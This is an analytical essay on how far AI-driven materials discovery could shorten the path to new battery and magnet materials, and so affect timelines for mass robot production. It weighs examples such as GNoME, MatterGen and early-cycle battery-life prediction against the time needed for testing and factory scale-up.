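AI has made it much easier to find candidate materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a program called GNoME had predicted about 380,000 stable crystals, far more than chemists had known. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire reported in 2025 that they had used AI to extract data on about 67,000 magnetic compounds from scientific papers, and had identified 25 previously unrecognised ones that stay magnetic at high temperatures.

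A listed compound still needs much more work before it can be used in a motor. A permanent magnet has to resist demagnetization as well as stay magnetic when hot. Manufacturers also have to be able to make it in bulk from elements that are cheap enough, and shape it without ruining it.

Some of the best-known evidence for AI-driven materials discovery has not held up well. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a program that proposes crystals with properties the user asks for. They had one made in a laboratory, and its stiffness came within about 20 percent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound had been known since the 1970s and was already in the program's training data. A widely discussed economics paper had claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials after they started using AI. In May 2025 the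 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

AI could still help, but even a perfect search tool would save only the time spent finding a material. In an invented example, a new battery material takes 3 years to find, 2 to make reliably, 3 to test and 4 to bring to full production. If AI made the search ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 9.3. If AI halved the time for every step, the total would fall to 6.

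Testing is hard to speed up because some of it has to happen in real time. If charging and discharging a cell takes four hours, 1,000 cycles take more than five months, no matter how good the software is. AI can help a little too. In 2019 Severson and colleagues used data from the first 100 cycles of commercial battery cells to predict how long the cells would last, with an average error of about 9 percent. A manufacturer could use such predictions to drop bad designs early. But a model trained on one type of cell may fail on a new chemistry, where a manufacturer would need it most.

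Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that very few people have tried to estimate how much time AI could save on a particular technology. It proposes picking a technology, stating how capable the AI is and what equipment it can use, and estimating how long the work would take. Until someone does this for batteries or magnets, a confident forecast in either direction is mostly guesswork.

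### When a discovery would move the date

A discovery could change the date if the task requires something that extra robots can't provide, such as the strength to hold a struggling adult. If better motors and software weren't enough, when robots begin to make arrests could depend on the discovery of a denser battery or a stronger magnet. Robots already watch people, so such a discovery would not affect when that began.

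A substitute for rare-earth magnets could matter to a country that China refuses to supply, but the country might do better to build its own magnet plant. In 2025 the American government agreed to back a second magnet plant for MP Materials, a mining company. The plant was due to start up in 2028 and would raise the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. At 2 kilograms per robot, that would be enough for five million robots a year, though carmakers and weapons makers would want most of it. A new magnet would have to reach production faster than Sagawa's did to be ready before 2028.

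The remaining possibility is that AI shortens the whole path from the search for new materials to the factory. But the same AI could help engineers plan production lines, find faults and train workers. AgiBot says its first robot workstation in a factory took about four months to set up and copying it took one to two weeks. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human management throughout and expect robots building robots to speed up production further after the first few waves.

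If AI doubled the speed of both production growth and materials development, the tripling path would reach two million robots in mid-2028, and an 11-year materials project begun at the end of 2026 would finish in mid-2032. A new material would arrive first only if AI sped up materials development much more than robot production, which seems unlikely because the new material would need a factory too.
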